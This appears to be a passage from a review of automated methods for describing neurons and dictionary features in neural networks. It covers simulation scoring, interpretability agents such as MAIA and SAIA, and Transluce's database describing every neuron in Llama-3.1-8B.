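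The computation required has been the main obstacle to wider use of simulation. In one comparison cited by *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, simulating five examples took 74 seconds, while a simpler test of whether a text fits the description took about 4. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) uses such tests, while Transluce trained a smaller model specifically as a simulator. Simulation remains in use in 2026. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) includes it as one of four scores and has Google's Gemini Flash write its predictions directly as numbers from 0 to 10. *NeuronScope* (2026) divides a polysemantic neuron's activity into parts and looks for the description that best predicts held-out activations for each part.

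## Agents that run experiments on a neuron

The explainers described so far work from preselected evidence. Suppose the 15 images that most activate a neuron all show dogs wearing bow ties. The neuron may respond to dogs, to bow ties, or only to the two together, and even a perfect captioner could not tell which from those images. Testing the neuron on a picture of a child in a bow tie would help settle it.

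OpenAI's revision step, in which GPT-4 wrote possible counterexamples, already involved some experimentation. Researchers at MIT built their whole method around it, with a language model that chooses inputs, runs the unit on them, reads the outputs and decides what to try next. They call such a system an automated interpretability agent.

### Functions with known answers

OpenAI's neuron puzzles had known answers, but there were only 19 of them. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides 2,275 functions with known behaviour for testing agents and other explainers. An agent can run each function but can't read its code.

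A thousand of the functions are numeric, such as ax + b or a sine wave. Another thousand change strings, for example by reversing a word or replacing one letter with another, and most of these combine two operations. There are 200 entity functions, which take a word and return a number close to 1 if it is related to a hidden concept such as Greek mythology. Sixty of these have two hidden concepts, to imitate polysemantic neurons. The last 75 are relation functions, which apply a factual rule such as mapping a country to its capital.

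A language model, Vicuna-13B, implements the entity and relation functions. For an entity, the model is instructed to answer 1 if the word is related to the concept and 0 if not, and the function returns p(1) / (p(0) + p(1)), where p is the probability of each answer. Words that people had listed as related to a concept scored 0.85 on average, and words listed for other concepts scored 0.08.

Some functions have complications meant to resemble those of real networks. About 15% of the numeric functions have random noise added to their output, and 15% return meaningless values on part of their range. Fifty of the relation functions return "undefined" for some inputs. For example, one gives the capital of every country except those in South America. These last two kinds are a good model of what an auditor might look for, a component that works normally except on one group of inputs.

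The agent describes each function in words, in code, or both. Code for a numeric function passes if its mean squared error, divided by the mean square of the true function, is below 0.1. Code for a string function passes if it gives exactly the right output on ten test inputs.

Schwettmann and colleagues tested descriptions in words with what they call a unit test. A judge receives the description and three cases, only one of which comes from the function, and picks the case that fits. If the description is "maps countries to their capitals", the cases might be Germany → Berlin, Germany → Europe and ruby → red. The judge does this for ten sets of three cases, and guessing would score 0.33.

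The judge is a version of Vicuna trained for this task. Given correct descriptions, it picked the right case at least 95% of the time, and its scores for GPT-4's descriptions correlated at about 0.9 with human judges' scores. The unit test is also more sensitive than asking a model whether two descriptions agree. When asked to do this, GPT-4 treated "transportation" and "road transportation" as the same.

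### How an agent found "road transport"

One of the published dialogues shows GPT-4 working on an entity function whose hidden concept is road transport. It tested 25 words in four rounds:

| Round | Words tested | Clearly raised outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | cat, dog, fish, tree, car, house | car 0.98 |
| 2 | love, hate, happiness, sadness, bicycle, airplane | bicycle 0.41 |
| 3 | train, bus, boat, walking, running, swimming, lion, television | bus 0.98, train 0.13 |
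| 4 | motorcycle, scooter, helicopter, submarine, spaceship | motorcycle 0.95, scooter 0.54 |

After the second round, GPT-4 proposed that the function responds to transport. It then tested words for rail, water and air travel, with unrelated words as controls, and concluded that the function is selective for "ground transportation vehicles". A captioner that received only "car", "bus" and "motorcycle" could not have ruled out aircraft and boats.

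The description is still slightly wrong, because trains are ground transportation but "train" scored only 0.13. GPT-4 did not follow this up with "tram" or "railway". It also never tried "highway" or "traffic", so it had no evidence that the function responds only to vehicles.

Luck also helped, because "car" was among the first six words. Everyday words would reveal almost nothing about FIND's functions for arachnids or for *The New York Times*.

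### Search was the main bottleneck

To measure how much this matters, Schwettmann and colleagues compared three settings. In one, the agent started from nothing. In another, which they named after MILAN, the model wrote a description from ten fixed inputs and their outputs without running any tests. In the combined setting, it started from the same ten inputs and could then experiment. GPT-4's unit-test scores were:

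| Setting | Entities | Relations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiments only | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Fixed exemplars only | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Exemplars, then experiments | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Two of the ten inputs were always related to the function, so the model did not have to search for something that activated it. On entities, even GPT-3.5 scored 0.88 with the exemplars and experiments, up from 0.39 with experiments alone. It could evidently name a concept from a couple of examples but had trouble finding them. For a real neuron, such examples are easy to get from a large dataset.

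Once GPT-4 had exemplars, running experiments did not improve its score on entities but raised its score on relations by 0.18. Experiments probably helped more on relations because two inputs with their outputs may fit several rules, while two related words are almost enough to identify a concept.

GPT-4 also had problems other than search. Its code passed for only 33% of numeric functions and 23% of string functions. In one published dialogue, the function stays at about 9.7 and then falls steeply to 0.7 between x = 4 and x = 8. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50, so it had all the data it needed, but it wrote that the fall happens between −6 and 0. The code would still pass. It is wrong only in a narrow interval, so its normalised error over the whole numbers from −128 to 128 is about 0.04, well under the limit of 0.1.

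The unit test is lenient in a similar way. Only two of its ten test cases come from the corrupted part of a relation function, so a description that ignores the exception can still get eight right. GPT-4 almost never found these exceptions, yet relations with an exception scored slightly higher than those without. The score of 0.92 is therefore not evidence that an agent would notice a component that treats one group of inputs differently.

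The best agent, GPT-4 in 2023, failed to describe 48% of all the functions adequately. Llama-2 often made up outputs without running the function. Current models are much stronger, so 48% is a poor guide to how an agent would perform now. The lenient scoring would affect a newer model's results just as much.

### MAIA's tools

The same group then moved from artificial functions to neurons in image models. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, an agent built on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. In MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, Rott Shaham described the goal as "an AI researcher that can conduct interpretability experiments autonomously".

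MAIA runs its experiments by writing short Python programs with a two-part library. One part, System, gives access to a neuron. For each image, it returns the neuron's highest activation and a copy of the image with the most active region highlighted.

The other part, called Tools, supplies images and helps interpret them. One function finds the 15 images in a standard photograph set that most activate the neuron. Others generate a new image from a text prompt or edit an image as instructed, for example by replacing a dog with a lion. MAIA can also ask a fresh instance of GPT-4V to describe the highlighted regions. This instance has no access to MAIA's current hypotheses, so they can't influence its description.

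MAIA is instructed to list several hypotheses, test all of them, revise the list, and continue until the experiments have confirmed or ruled out each one. It often starts with the 15 images that activate the neuron most and then runs more specific tests. For one neuron, it added antelope horns to a picture of a horse to see whether the horns changed the activation, a comparison that a dataset of real photographs is unlikely to contain.

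### Synthetic neurons

Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 synthetic neurons, which do for images what FIND's functions do for text. Each combines a model that detects objects from a text prompt with one that outlines them. The "activation" is the detector's confidence that the concept is in the image. Some neurons respond to one concept, such as stripes, and some to either of two, such as trains or instruments. Others respond to one concept only if another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

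Human judges saw the true label and two descriptions, and chose the description that matched the label better. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons. Human experts using the same tools as MAIA had also described a quarter of the neurons. The judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to the experts' in 53% of comparisons, and the experts' to MILAN's in 83%.

These neurons are probably easier to describe than real ones, because they respond only to things a detector can find from a short phrase. Rott Shaham and colleagues point out that these neurons can't imitate a neuron that detects edges, or one that responds to the spoke-like pattern shared by flower petals and bicycle wheels.

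### Seven images that should work and seven that should not

The researchers tested whether descriptions of real neurons predict the neurons' activations on new images. They used 100 neurons from each of three models: ResNet-152, an image classifier; DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels; and CLIP's image encoder.

For each description, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should strongly activate the neuron and seven for unrelated images. For "intricate masks", it might write "a Venetian mask" and "a red bus". The researchers pooled the 42 prompts based on MAIA's, MILAN's and the experts' descriptions. Another instance of GPT-4 then chose the seven prompts that best fitted each description and the seven that fitted it worst. DALL-E 3, an image generator, produced the images, and the researchers measured the neuron's activation on them.

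Pooling the prompts can reveal incomplete descriptions. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs but one method's description is only "trains", the pool may contain a dog prompt written for another method. That prompt looks unrelated to "trains", so it can end up among the seven neutral ones and raise the neutral average. This works only if at least one method has found the missing concept.

The average activations on the images that should activate the neuron were:

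| Model | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Human experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.37 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 0.44 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.36 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

In each model, the methods' averages on neutral images differed by less than 0.4. For MAIA on DINO, this comparison uses the per-layer results because the printed average does not match them. MAIA beat MILAN in all three models and came close to the experts in two. The experts' results cover only a quarter of the neurons.

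CLIP-Dissect, an older method that labels neurons without running experiments, is harder for MAIA to beat. MAIA led it by 0.13 on ResNet-152 and 0.05 on CLIP, which are small margins for a method that requires so much more work. The lead on DINO was large, but nearly all of it came from 25 neurons in one layer, where MAIA averaged 6.31 and CLIP-Dissect 0.81. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that a few neurons with a large range can dominate an average of raw activations. When they scaled each neuron by its own range in ResNet-152 and CLIP, MAIA's lead remained small.

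In a separate test, people found MAIA's descriptions more useful than MILAN's. Participants read a description and chose which of four sets of images strongly activated the neuron, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. On DINO, they were right 48% of the time with MILAN's descriptions, 67% with MAIA's and 81% with the experts'. MAIA's descriptions also ranked between the other two on ResNet-152 and CLIP.

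### Removing neurons that respond to the background

Better evidence that experiments help comes from a task where the images that most activate a neuron are misleading. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a small classifier on pictures of four dog breeds, in which each breed usually appeared against its own type of background. The classifier's accuracy was 73.1% on test pictures where the pairings changed.

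MAIA ran experiments on the 50 most informative neurons in the last layer and selected 22 that appeared to respond to a breed regardless of the background. A new classifier that used only those neurons reached 83.7%. Choosing 22 neurons by a standard statistical method gave 75.7%, and keeping all 50 gave 77.9%.

The researchers also had GPT-4V caption each neuron's top images, without running experiments, and kept the 23 neurons whose captions were about dogs. Accuracy was 69.0%, lower than with no selection, even though the same model had produced the best selection when it could experiment. This makes sense, since a neuron that responds to snow will have top images full of huskies if huskies always appear in snow. However, the instructions also differed. MAIA was told to find out whether each neuron was robust, while the captioner was told only to describe the images.

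### What limits MAIA

Rott Shaham and colleagues removed some of MAIA's tools to see which mattered. On average, MAIA performed worse with only the top-activating images or only generated images than with its full set of tools.

Replacing MAIA's original image generator, Stable Diffusion, with DALL-E 3 raised the average activation on images that should activate the neuron from 3.56 to 4.64 for ResNet-152 and from 3.62 to 4.34 for CLIP. It made little difference for DINO. The researchers conclude that MAIA is limited more by the quality of its tools than by its ability to use them. But DALL-E 3 also made the test images, so part of the gain may come from exploring the neuron with the same kind of image used in the test.

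The original tools caused errors. Stable Diffusion sometimes drew a flag when prompted for a flagpole without one, and the editing model often failed to remove objects. MAIA's instructions therefore recommend replacing an object ("replace the bowtie with a plain shirt") rather than removing it. If an edit fails and MAIA doesn't detect it, the change will seem to have had no effect.

Confirmation bias is a more basic weakness. In one case, MAIA generated an underwater picture that activated the neuron more than any of the top photographs. It then stopped and gave a description specific to that picture, without testing any others. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA also draws conclusions from small samples, and advise having a person supervise it. They add that MAIA's failure to find a problem in a model is not evidence that the model has none.

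### An agent that tests its own conclusion

SAIA, a successor from the same group, addresses the tendency to stop too early. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) applies SAIA to a model's output score for an object instead of to a single neuron. The agent tries to find what else in the picture raises that score.

SAIA first runs experiments much as MAIA does. When it reaches a conclusion, a separate instance of the same language model writes prompts for two sets of images to test it. For the conclusion that a model detects teddy bears better in educational settings, both sets show teddy bears, but only one shows educational settings. If the tested model's average scores for the two sets are too close, SAIA receives the images and scores and starts another round. In this example, the scores turned out to depend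 on whether a child was interacting with the bear. SAIA can run up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four.

To test SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 artificial detectors that each give a lower score when a particular attribute, such as a beach behind a bird, is missing. SAIA's conclusions improved over successive rounds and were better than those of agents without the self-test. On real models, SAIA found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

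The second finding would matter to anyone using YOLOv8 in a car, and a list of top images might not have revealed it, since pictures of pedestrians often contain crosswalks. The self-test can reject a wrong conclusion, but it can't detect a second attribute that neither instance of the language model varies.

### Agents for language models

Experiments are simpler in language models because the agent can write its own test sentences instead of relying on an image generator. Most of this work has been on dictionary features rather than neurons.

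In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 propose four explanations of a feature from the ten texts that activated it most. The agent then wrote a sentence to test each one, and accepted, rejected or refined the explanation based on the feature's activation. They compared the results with descriptions that GPT-5 wrote in one pass using Neuronpedia's method. For one feature, the one-pass description was "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The agent tried sentences with "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the description to "can't". For another feature, the agent found that it responds to locks in program code but not to "He turned the lock on the door."

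The comparison used two scores, generative accuracy and predictive accuracy. For generative accuracy, a language model writes new sentences from the description alone, and the score is the share of them that raise the feature's activation to at least half of its highest known value. Predictive accuracy is another name for the simulation score. Averaged over four layers in each of three models, generative accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.59, while predictive accuracy rose only from 0.64 to 0.71.

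The "can't" feature suggests why the gains are so different. Its broad description, like the description "stop" for OpenAI's "don't stop" neuron, scores almost as well as a precise one when the test texts contain few counterexamples. But sentences written from the broad description will often use "won't" or "don't", which don't activate the feature. Generative accuracy, in turn, doesn't detect descriptions that are too narrow. If a feature responded to both "can't" and French verbs, the description "can't" could still score a perfect 1.0. The averages also come from only ten features per layer.

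In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) address overly broad descriptions by testing each hypothesis on 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not. Their agent ranks the hypotheses on seven measures, revises them and repeats the process. In one example, the one-pass description concerned expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. The refined description identified the informal French that the prompts had in common, which the first had missed.

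A refined description ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are less impressive than they look because the agent ran up to four rounds of refinement, so the original description could be ranked against four refined ones. If the five were ranked at random, a refined one would come first 80% of the time. A fairer test would compare the original with only the final version.

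If several descriptions with different meanings score about equally well, the agent labels the feature polysemantic and reports them all.

### The cost of experiments

Han and colleagues report that their agent uses between 26,500 and 31,500 tokens per turn, depending on how many explanations it starts with, and a feature can take several turns. One turn uses about as many tokens as 11 one-pass prompts in OpenAI's original format, or 28 in the shorter format that Lee and colleagues tested.

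Running an agent for one turn on each of the 917,504 neuron polarities in Llama-3.1-8B would take at least 24 billion tokens, compared with about 2 billion for one prompt each in OpenAI's format.

OpenAI described 307,200 neurons in one project, but agents have been tested on far fewer. The main tests of MAIA covered 300 real neurons, and those of SAGE covered 120 features. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tested 1,600 features with the cheap GPT-4o mini but only 60 with Claude 4 Sonnet. Human experts are slower than the agents. Using MAIA's tools, they needed a median of seven experiments per neuron, and as many as 39 for difficult ones.

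Experimenting only on units already found to matter keeps the cost down. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) first choose the few dozen dictionary features that a classifier needs for its task, then have an agent name them. They consider this kind of naming too expensive for a full dictionary. They also recommend that a person check the names, which is feasible for a few dozen features but not for thousands.

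## Transluce's descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B

Transluce gave up experiments so that it could describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B. A small language model writes many candidate descriptions of each neuron from a fixed set of exemplars, a second model scores them, and the highest-scoring one goes into a database. Choi and colleagues based this method on OpenAI's 2023 project, but replaced GPT-4 with smaller models that they trained for each task.

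### Exemplars from chats and web pages

Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on web text before turning it into a chat model, so Choi and colleagues looked for exemplars in both web text and chats. They used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of a million chatbot conversations, and a 10-billion-token subset of FineWeb, a collection of web pages.

Each excerpt has up to 95 tokens. The first 30 are always the same opening that Llama's chat format places before a user's message, including a knowledge cutoff and a date. The rest are either the beginning of a conversation or 65 consecutive tokens from a web page. Llama therefore processes the web text as though a user had pasted it into a chat. Because the excerpts are short, a neuron that responds only late in a long conversation may have no good exemplars.

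Choi and colleagues ranked the excerpts by the highest activation a neuron reached at any token, and again by the lowest, so each neuron has one set of exemplars for each polarity. They also divided the excerpts equally into training, validation and test parts. They drew the explainer's evidence from the training part, used the validation part to choose between candidate descriptions, and kept the test part for a comparison with a human expert.

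Finding exemplars for all neurons took about 64 hours on two A100 GPUs, according to Transluce's *Neuron Descriptions Generation*, the instructions that accompany the code. The sample command runs a million excerpts through Llama, half from each source, and keeps 100 per neuron.

### From exemplars to candidate descriptions

Each prompt to the explainer contains 10 to 20 exemplars, with double curly brackets around the tokens that activate the neuron most, as in "the {{learning}} rate". It contains no activation values, whereas OpenAI's prompt had one beside every token. The threshold for the brackets varies so that every prompt has at least three marked tokens. One flaw is that Llama's tokenizer splits some characters across tokens, which can put nonsense symbols in the prompt.

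The prompt also includes one worked example from OpenAI's 19 neuron puzzles. Choi and colleagues changed the worked example and the selection of exemplars between attempts so that the candidates would differ.

The positive polarity of L31/N8883, a neuron in the last layer, shows why one attempt is not enough. Its displayed exemplars are a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Russian answer about data sets, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. These are five of the explainer's candidates:

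| Candidate description | Simulation score |
| --- | --- |
| Word fragments "ab", "stab", "LAB", "CAB", "aty", "НАБ", "EB" | 0.86 |
| Certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| "Specific delimited terms", particularly technical ones | 0.04 |
| Terms related to technical information or official documents | 0.01 |

The four texts share no subject, but each contains the letters "ab" or their Russian equivalent: "ABLE", "наборов", "NOTABUG" and "stabilito". Only the first candidate identifies this pattern. Another seems to link the neuron to stability because of the fragment "stab", and the one about "delimited terms" describes the brackets that Choi and colleagues added. Even the best candidate is a list of fragments instead of a rule, and two of its seven fragments don't contain "ab".

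Each candidate description's simulation score comes from five random validation excerpts and the 20 that activate the neuron most. Choi and colleagues included the random excerpts to penalise broad descriptions, which would lead a simulator to predict activity where there is none.

### A simulator small enough for 23 million candidates

With 25 candidates for each of 917,504 polarities, the simulator had to score about 23 million descriptions on 25 excerpts each. OpenAI's method was too slow for this because it needed a large model and a long prompt. Only a large model could do the task from instructions alone, and the prompt included a tab and a placeholder for every token.

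Choi and colleagues instead fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict a neuron's activations directly. The input is a description, such as "phrases indicating due dates or deadlines for submissions or applications", and a text, such as "Submissions are due September 1st", with no instructions, worked examples or placeholders. At each token of the text (eight in this example), the model learns to output the neuron's activation as a whole number from 0 to 10 instead of predicting the next token.

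The training data was harder to get. A simulator should learn from accurate descriptions paired with real activations. If the description of L31/N8883 in the training data were "terms related to technical information", the simulator would learn to predict activity on "stabilito" from an unrelated phrase. But nobody had thousands of accurate descriptions, and selecting them automatically requires a simulator.

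Choi and colleagues solved this in two stages. They trained the first simulator on randomly chosen candidate descriptions, good and bad, for both polarities of 2,109 neurons, which gave 105,450 pairs of a description and an excerpt. They then used this simulator to rank the candidates for a new sample of 2,000 neurons, and trained a second simulator on only the top-ranked candidate for each. They used the second simulator to choose the descriptions in the database.

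The first stage included 2,109 neurons, 109 of them because at least one of their candidate descriptions mentioned a special token, such as the marker that opens every text. The simulator uses Llama's own tokenizer, and at first it couldn't score descriptions that contained special tokens. Choi and colleagues added four new tokens to its vocabulary to stand in for them.

Simulation took 2,891 GPU-hours, with each GPU processing an average of about 55 excerpts per second. This was hundreds of times faster than the simulation timing cited by *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, although the hardware may have differed.

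### Three explainers and one database

Choi and colleagues also trained the explainer. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write 50 candidate descriptions per polarity for 2,000 neurons and kept the highest-scoring one for each polarity of each neuron. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to produce that description directly from the exemplars, a form of distillation in which a model learns to produce in one attempt what previously took many. The fine-tuned version no longer needed a worked example in its prompt.

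They repeated the process with an open model, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on descriptions of 8,000 neurons from the finished database.

| Explainer | Fine-tuned on | Used for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | Nothing | Candidates for training the next explainer |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini | Best of 50 candidates, 2,000 neurons | All descriptions in the database, best of 25 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | Database descriptions of 8,000 neurons | Public release of the weights |

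Choi and colleagues therefore generated the database with a different explainer from the one people can download. The downloadable Llama version scored slightly higher, but the number of GPUs available limited its speed, and they could produce descriptions faster through OpenAI's commercial service. Someone who runs the downloaded explainer on a Llama neuron should expect a description of similar quality to the published one, in different words.

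### Returns from more candidates

The five candidates for L31/N8883 illustrate how the number of attempts affects the score. If the explainer had written only one of them, chosen at random, the expected score would be 0.25. The expected best score would be 0.45 with two candidates, 0.61 with three, 0.74 with four and 0.86 with all five, so each extra attempt helps less than the one before.

Choi and colleagues measured the same effect over 2,000 random neurons with the original GPT-4o-mini. The average score of the best of k candidates closely followed a power law that levels off, which has the general form

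score(k) = a − b · k^(−c).

Here a is the ceiling that the score approaches, b is the distance below the ceiling with a single candidate, and c sets how fast the distance shrinks. If c were 0.5, going from one candidate to four would halve the distance, and halving it again would take 16. A curve fitted to results for up to 25 candidates also predicted the averages for 26 to 50, so researchers can estimate from a small sample how much additional candidates would raise the score.

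Choi and colleagues estimate that the original GPT-4o-mini would need 150 candidate descriptions to match what the version fine-tuned through distillation achieves with 50. The fitted curves also level off at a higher score for the fine-tuned version, and at a slightly higher one still for the Llama explainer. If the curves hold for much larger numbers of candidates, the original model could not fully match either of the other two explainers, however many candidates it wrote.

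Some descriptions score well by chance, and choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates also favours these. Most of the published scores come from the same validation excerpts used to choose the description, because rescoring the whole database on test excerpts would have taken another 116 GPU-hours. Choi and colleagues checked 100 random neurons and found that test scores differed from validation scores by only 0.04 on average, so the inflation is small compared with the gains from sampling.

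### Changes to the prompt

Three experiments, all using the original GPT-4o-mini, tested the explainer's prompt. In the first, putting brackets around active tokens gave better descriptions than OpenAI's format. The fine-tuned simulator might have favoured the bracket format because it had learned from descriptions written that way, so Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 neurons with a simulator that had no such training. Brackets still gave better descriptions. Lee and colleagues had found that dropping the interleaved numbers helped GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4. GPT-4o-mini is also a small, cheap model, so both results are consistent with weaker explainers benefiting more from readable text.

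The second experiment varied the number of worked examples, and one example worked better than several. Choi and colleagues suggest that fewer examples lead to more varied candidate descriptions, which gives the selection step a wider range to choose from. They point out that this can't be the whole explanation, because one example was also better when the explainer wrote only one candidate. Perhaps the additional examples, which come from artificial puzzles, make the descriptions fit real neurons less well.

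In the third experiment, asking the explainer to reason step by step before answering lowered the scores. Choi and colleagues again suspect a loss of variety. They wrote two worked examples for the reasoning prompt, which may account for some of the drop, given the results of the second experiment. The finding is about a small model from 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models, which handle long reasoning much better.

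### Scores across the layers

Average scores fall from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rise again. All three explainers produced this pattern on a sample of 2,000 neurons, so it is not specific to the model that wrote the database's descriptions. *NeuronScope*, which scores several descriptions per neuron, reports a similar dip in Llama, with averages of 0.51 in layer 5, 0.39 in layer 10 and 0.52 in layer 20. Its average for layer 31 is 0.41, but it tested only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer it covered.

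In layers 14 to 18 and the last two layers, the distribution of scores has two peaks. Each of these layers seems to have one group of neurons with good descriptions and another with poor ones. The layer's average score represents neither group well, so a neuron's own score is a better guide to the quality of its description.

The most common scores in each layer are near or above 0.5, while in OpenAI's study of GPT-2 XL they were mostly near 0. Much of this difference comes from the procedure. Transluce scored descriptions on a larger share of strongly activating excerpts than OpenAI did, picked the best of 25 candidates and trained its simulator for the task. The higher scores therefore don't show that Llama's neurons are easier to describe than GPT-2 XL's.

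### Comparison with a human expert

To find out how well a person would describe neurons, Choi and colleagues had four experts describe several random ones. The expert whose descriptions scored consistently higher, one of the paper's authors, then described 100 more. For each of these neurons, the annotator saw the explainer's exemplars for one randomly chosen polarity, but not the explainer's descriptions.

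The annotator could also run the simulator to score a description on the validation excerpts, then revise it to raise the score. The annotator wrote an average of 3.01 descriptions per neuron and took six hours in total, or 3.6 minutes per neuron. Choi and colleagues then compared the annotator's best description with the best of the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini's 25 candidates on the test excerpts.

| Simulator | Automated | Human | Neurons where automated scored higher |
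| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not fine-tuned | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The second row is a check on the first, because the fine-tuned simulator had been trained on descriptions by a similar explainer and might have learned patterns of phrasing that a person wouldn't use. Choi and colleagues therefore rescored the descriptions with a larger Llama model, prompted using OpenAI's method. The automated descriptions still led by about a tenth, though less consistently. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 4 × 10⁻⁹ for the first row and p = 0.02 for the second).

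The annotator was a strong baseline, since they were the best of four, knew the project and received direct feedback on the metric used for the comparison. But the explainer had 25 attempts to the annotator's three, and the fine-tuned simulator had selected the winning descriptions in both rows. With only one annotator, the comparison also can't show how much experts differ. The result better supports Choi and colleagues' wording, that the descriptions are of similar quality to a human expert's on automated metrics, than the claim that machines now describe neurons better than people.

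OpenAI found the opposite in 2023, when contractors' descriptions scored higher than GPT-4's. GPT-4 was a much larger explainer than GPT-4o-mini, so the change is probably due more to sampling and fine-tuning than to the underlying model.

The human and automated scores were also correlated, meaning that neurons that were hard for the explainer tended to be hard for the annotator. Some low scores in the database therefore probably reflect neurons that have no good short description, or at least none that is easy to find from their top exemplars.

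### The cost of describing every neuron

The explainer processed 50.8 billion input tokens and generated 0.6 billion output tokens, for which OpenAI charged $15,951. GPU time for simulation cost another $5,174. The total was $21,125 for 458,752 neurons, or about 4.6 cents per neuron. Every neuron has two descriptions, each selected from 25 candidates, so the cost was about 2.3 cents per published description and about 0.1 cents per candidate.

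The input was more than twice the 24 billion tokens that an agent like SAGE would need for a single turn on every polarity. Transluce's pipeline was still cheap because the model it used had a low price. An agent built on an equally cheap model might be affordable, although it would also have to run its experiments on Llama.

The $0.046 excludes the cost of finding the exemplars, which took about 128 GPU-hours and at the same hourly rate would add around $230, or 1%. It also excludes the cost of training two simulators and the explainer, and of generating some 200,000 candidates to train the explainer. A second project on the same model could skip most of these steps, but one on a model with a different tokenizer could not, because the simulator has to give one prediction for each of the subject model's tokens. Transluce's code therefore works only if the simulator and the subject model divide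 text in the same way.

### The release and its users

Choi and colleagues published the descriptions on 23 October 2024. Eight days later, Transluce released the code in its repository *observatory* (2024), which also contains Monitor. Transluce also released the weights of the fine-tuned Llama explainer and of the simulator on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Anyone may reuse the code and both models under the MIT licence. The exemplars are available as a 427-gigabyte download, so other researchers can write or test descriptions without repeating the search for them.

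Transluce's *llama_8b_explainer* had 124 downloads in one month, and its page has no documentation. Few people download the weights, but several research groups have built on the descriptions or the method.

Transluce's researchers used the database to interpret circuits. When Arora and colleagues traced how Llama answers their state-capital question about Dallas, they found 257 neurons with a high estimated contribution. They picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Without descriptions, they would have had to go through the exemplars of all 257 neurons. But the selection left out the other 234, and some of the chosen descriptions fit their group only loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin"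 group responds mainly to words ending in "un".

In a follow-up paper, *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the released models to new evidence. They grouped neurons automatically by their role in a task and estimated how much each token of the prompt contributed to a group's activity. They bracketed the tokens that contributed most, as Choi and colleagues had done for active tokens, and gave the texts to the Llama explainer. For eight groups from the state-capitals task, the resulting descriptions scored 0.774 on average, against 0.779 for human ones. The explainer was trained only on activations of single neurons, so this suggests that it can handle related kinds of evidence.

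Researchers outside Transluce have used the database to look up neurons. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, gave Llama 54 prompts about moral questions and recorded which neurons Transluce's platform listed as active. They counted a neuron as related to ethics if its description matched a fixed set of rules. About 5% of the listed neurons did, whatever the type of prompt. The rank of the first such neuron varied much more. Its median was third for versions of the trolley problem, in which a person must choose between one death and five, and ninth for other dilemmas and role-play.

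Dasdan and colleagues did not check individual descriptions on their prompts, and they say that the counts don't show which neurons influenced Llama's answers. Their method also depends heavily on the wording of the descriptions. If a neuron responds to people being harmed but its description mentions only accidents or railways, their rules may not count it. Few users will check descriptions one by one in a database this large, so errors in the descriptions directly affect results like these.

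Other researchers have reused the method rather than the data. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) followed Choi and colleagues' procedure to train a simulator for dictionary features, using existing feature labels from Neuronpedia in place of neuron descriptions. *NeuronScope* took its exemplars from the same two text collections and scored its descriptions with a fine-tuned Llama simulator.

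Researchers have also come to use the descriptions as a baseline for new methods. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) used them as their strongest baseline among methods that start from exemplars. Their own descriptions, which they derived from the neurons' weights, won most of the comparisons.

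## What a description score measures and what it misses

Transluce's database contains, for each neuron and polarity, the candidate description with the highest simulation score. To conclude from a high score that a description is true, one has to assume that:

- if the description were wrong, some of the test texts would reveal it;
- the formula that compares predicted and real activations would then give a clearly lower score;
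- another sample of texts would give about the same score;
- the predictions come from the description, not from some other pattern in the test set;
- the simulator understands the description as a person would.

Experiments since 2023 have cast some doubt on each of these assumptions.

### Test sets with few near misses

Suppose a neuron is active only on the numbers in Bible references, such as "John 3:16", and the explainer describes it as "numbers". Transluce's method would score this description on the 20 excerpts that activate the neuron most and five random ones, a total of 1,625 tokens at 65 per excerpt. Say the top excerpts contain 60 numbers, all in Bible references, and the random excerpts contain four ordinary numbers, such as dates and prices.

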